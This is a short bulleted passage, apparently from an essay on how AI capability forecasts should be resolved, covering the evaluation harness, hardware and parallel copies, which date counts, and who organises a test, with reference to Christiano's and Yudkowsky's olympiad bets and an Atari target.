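- The harness. A question about GPT-6 Astra's "score" on ARC-AGI-3 would have two very different answers.
- The hardware and the number of parallel copies. Christiano's olympiad rules limit the hours but not how many computers can work during them.
- Which date counts. Yudkowsky's olympiad forecast was about when the capability would exist, while Christiano's rules required a system that was ready before the contest.
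- Who will run the test, and what happens if nobody does. The 20-minute Atari target has no organiser, so its author could have named one, set a test date and offered to pay for the human players.
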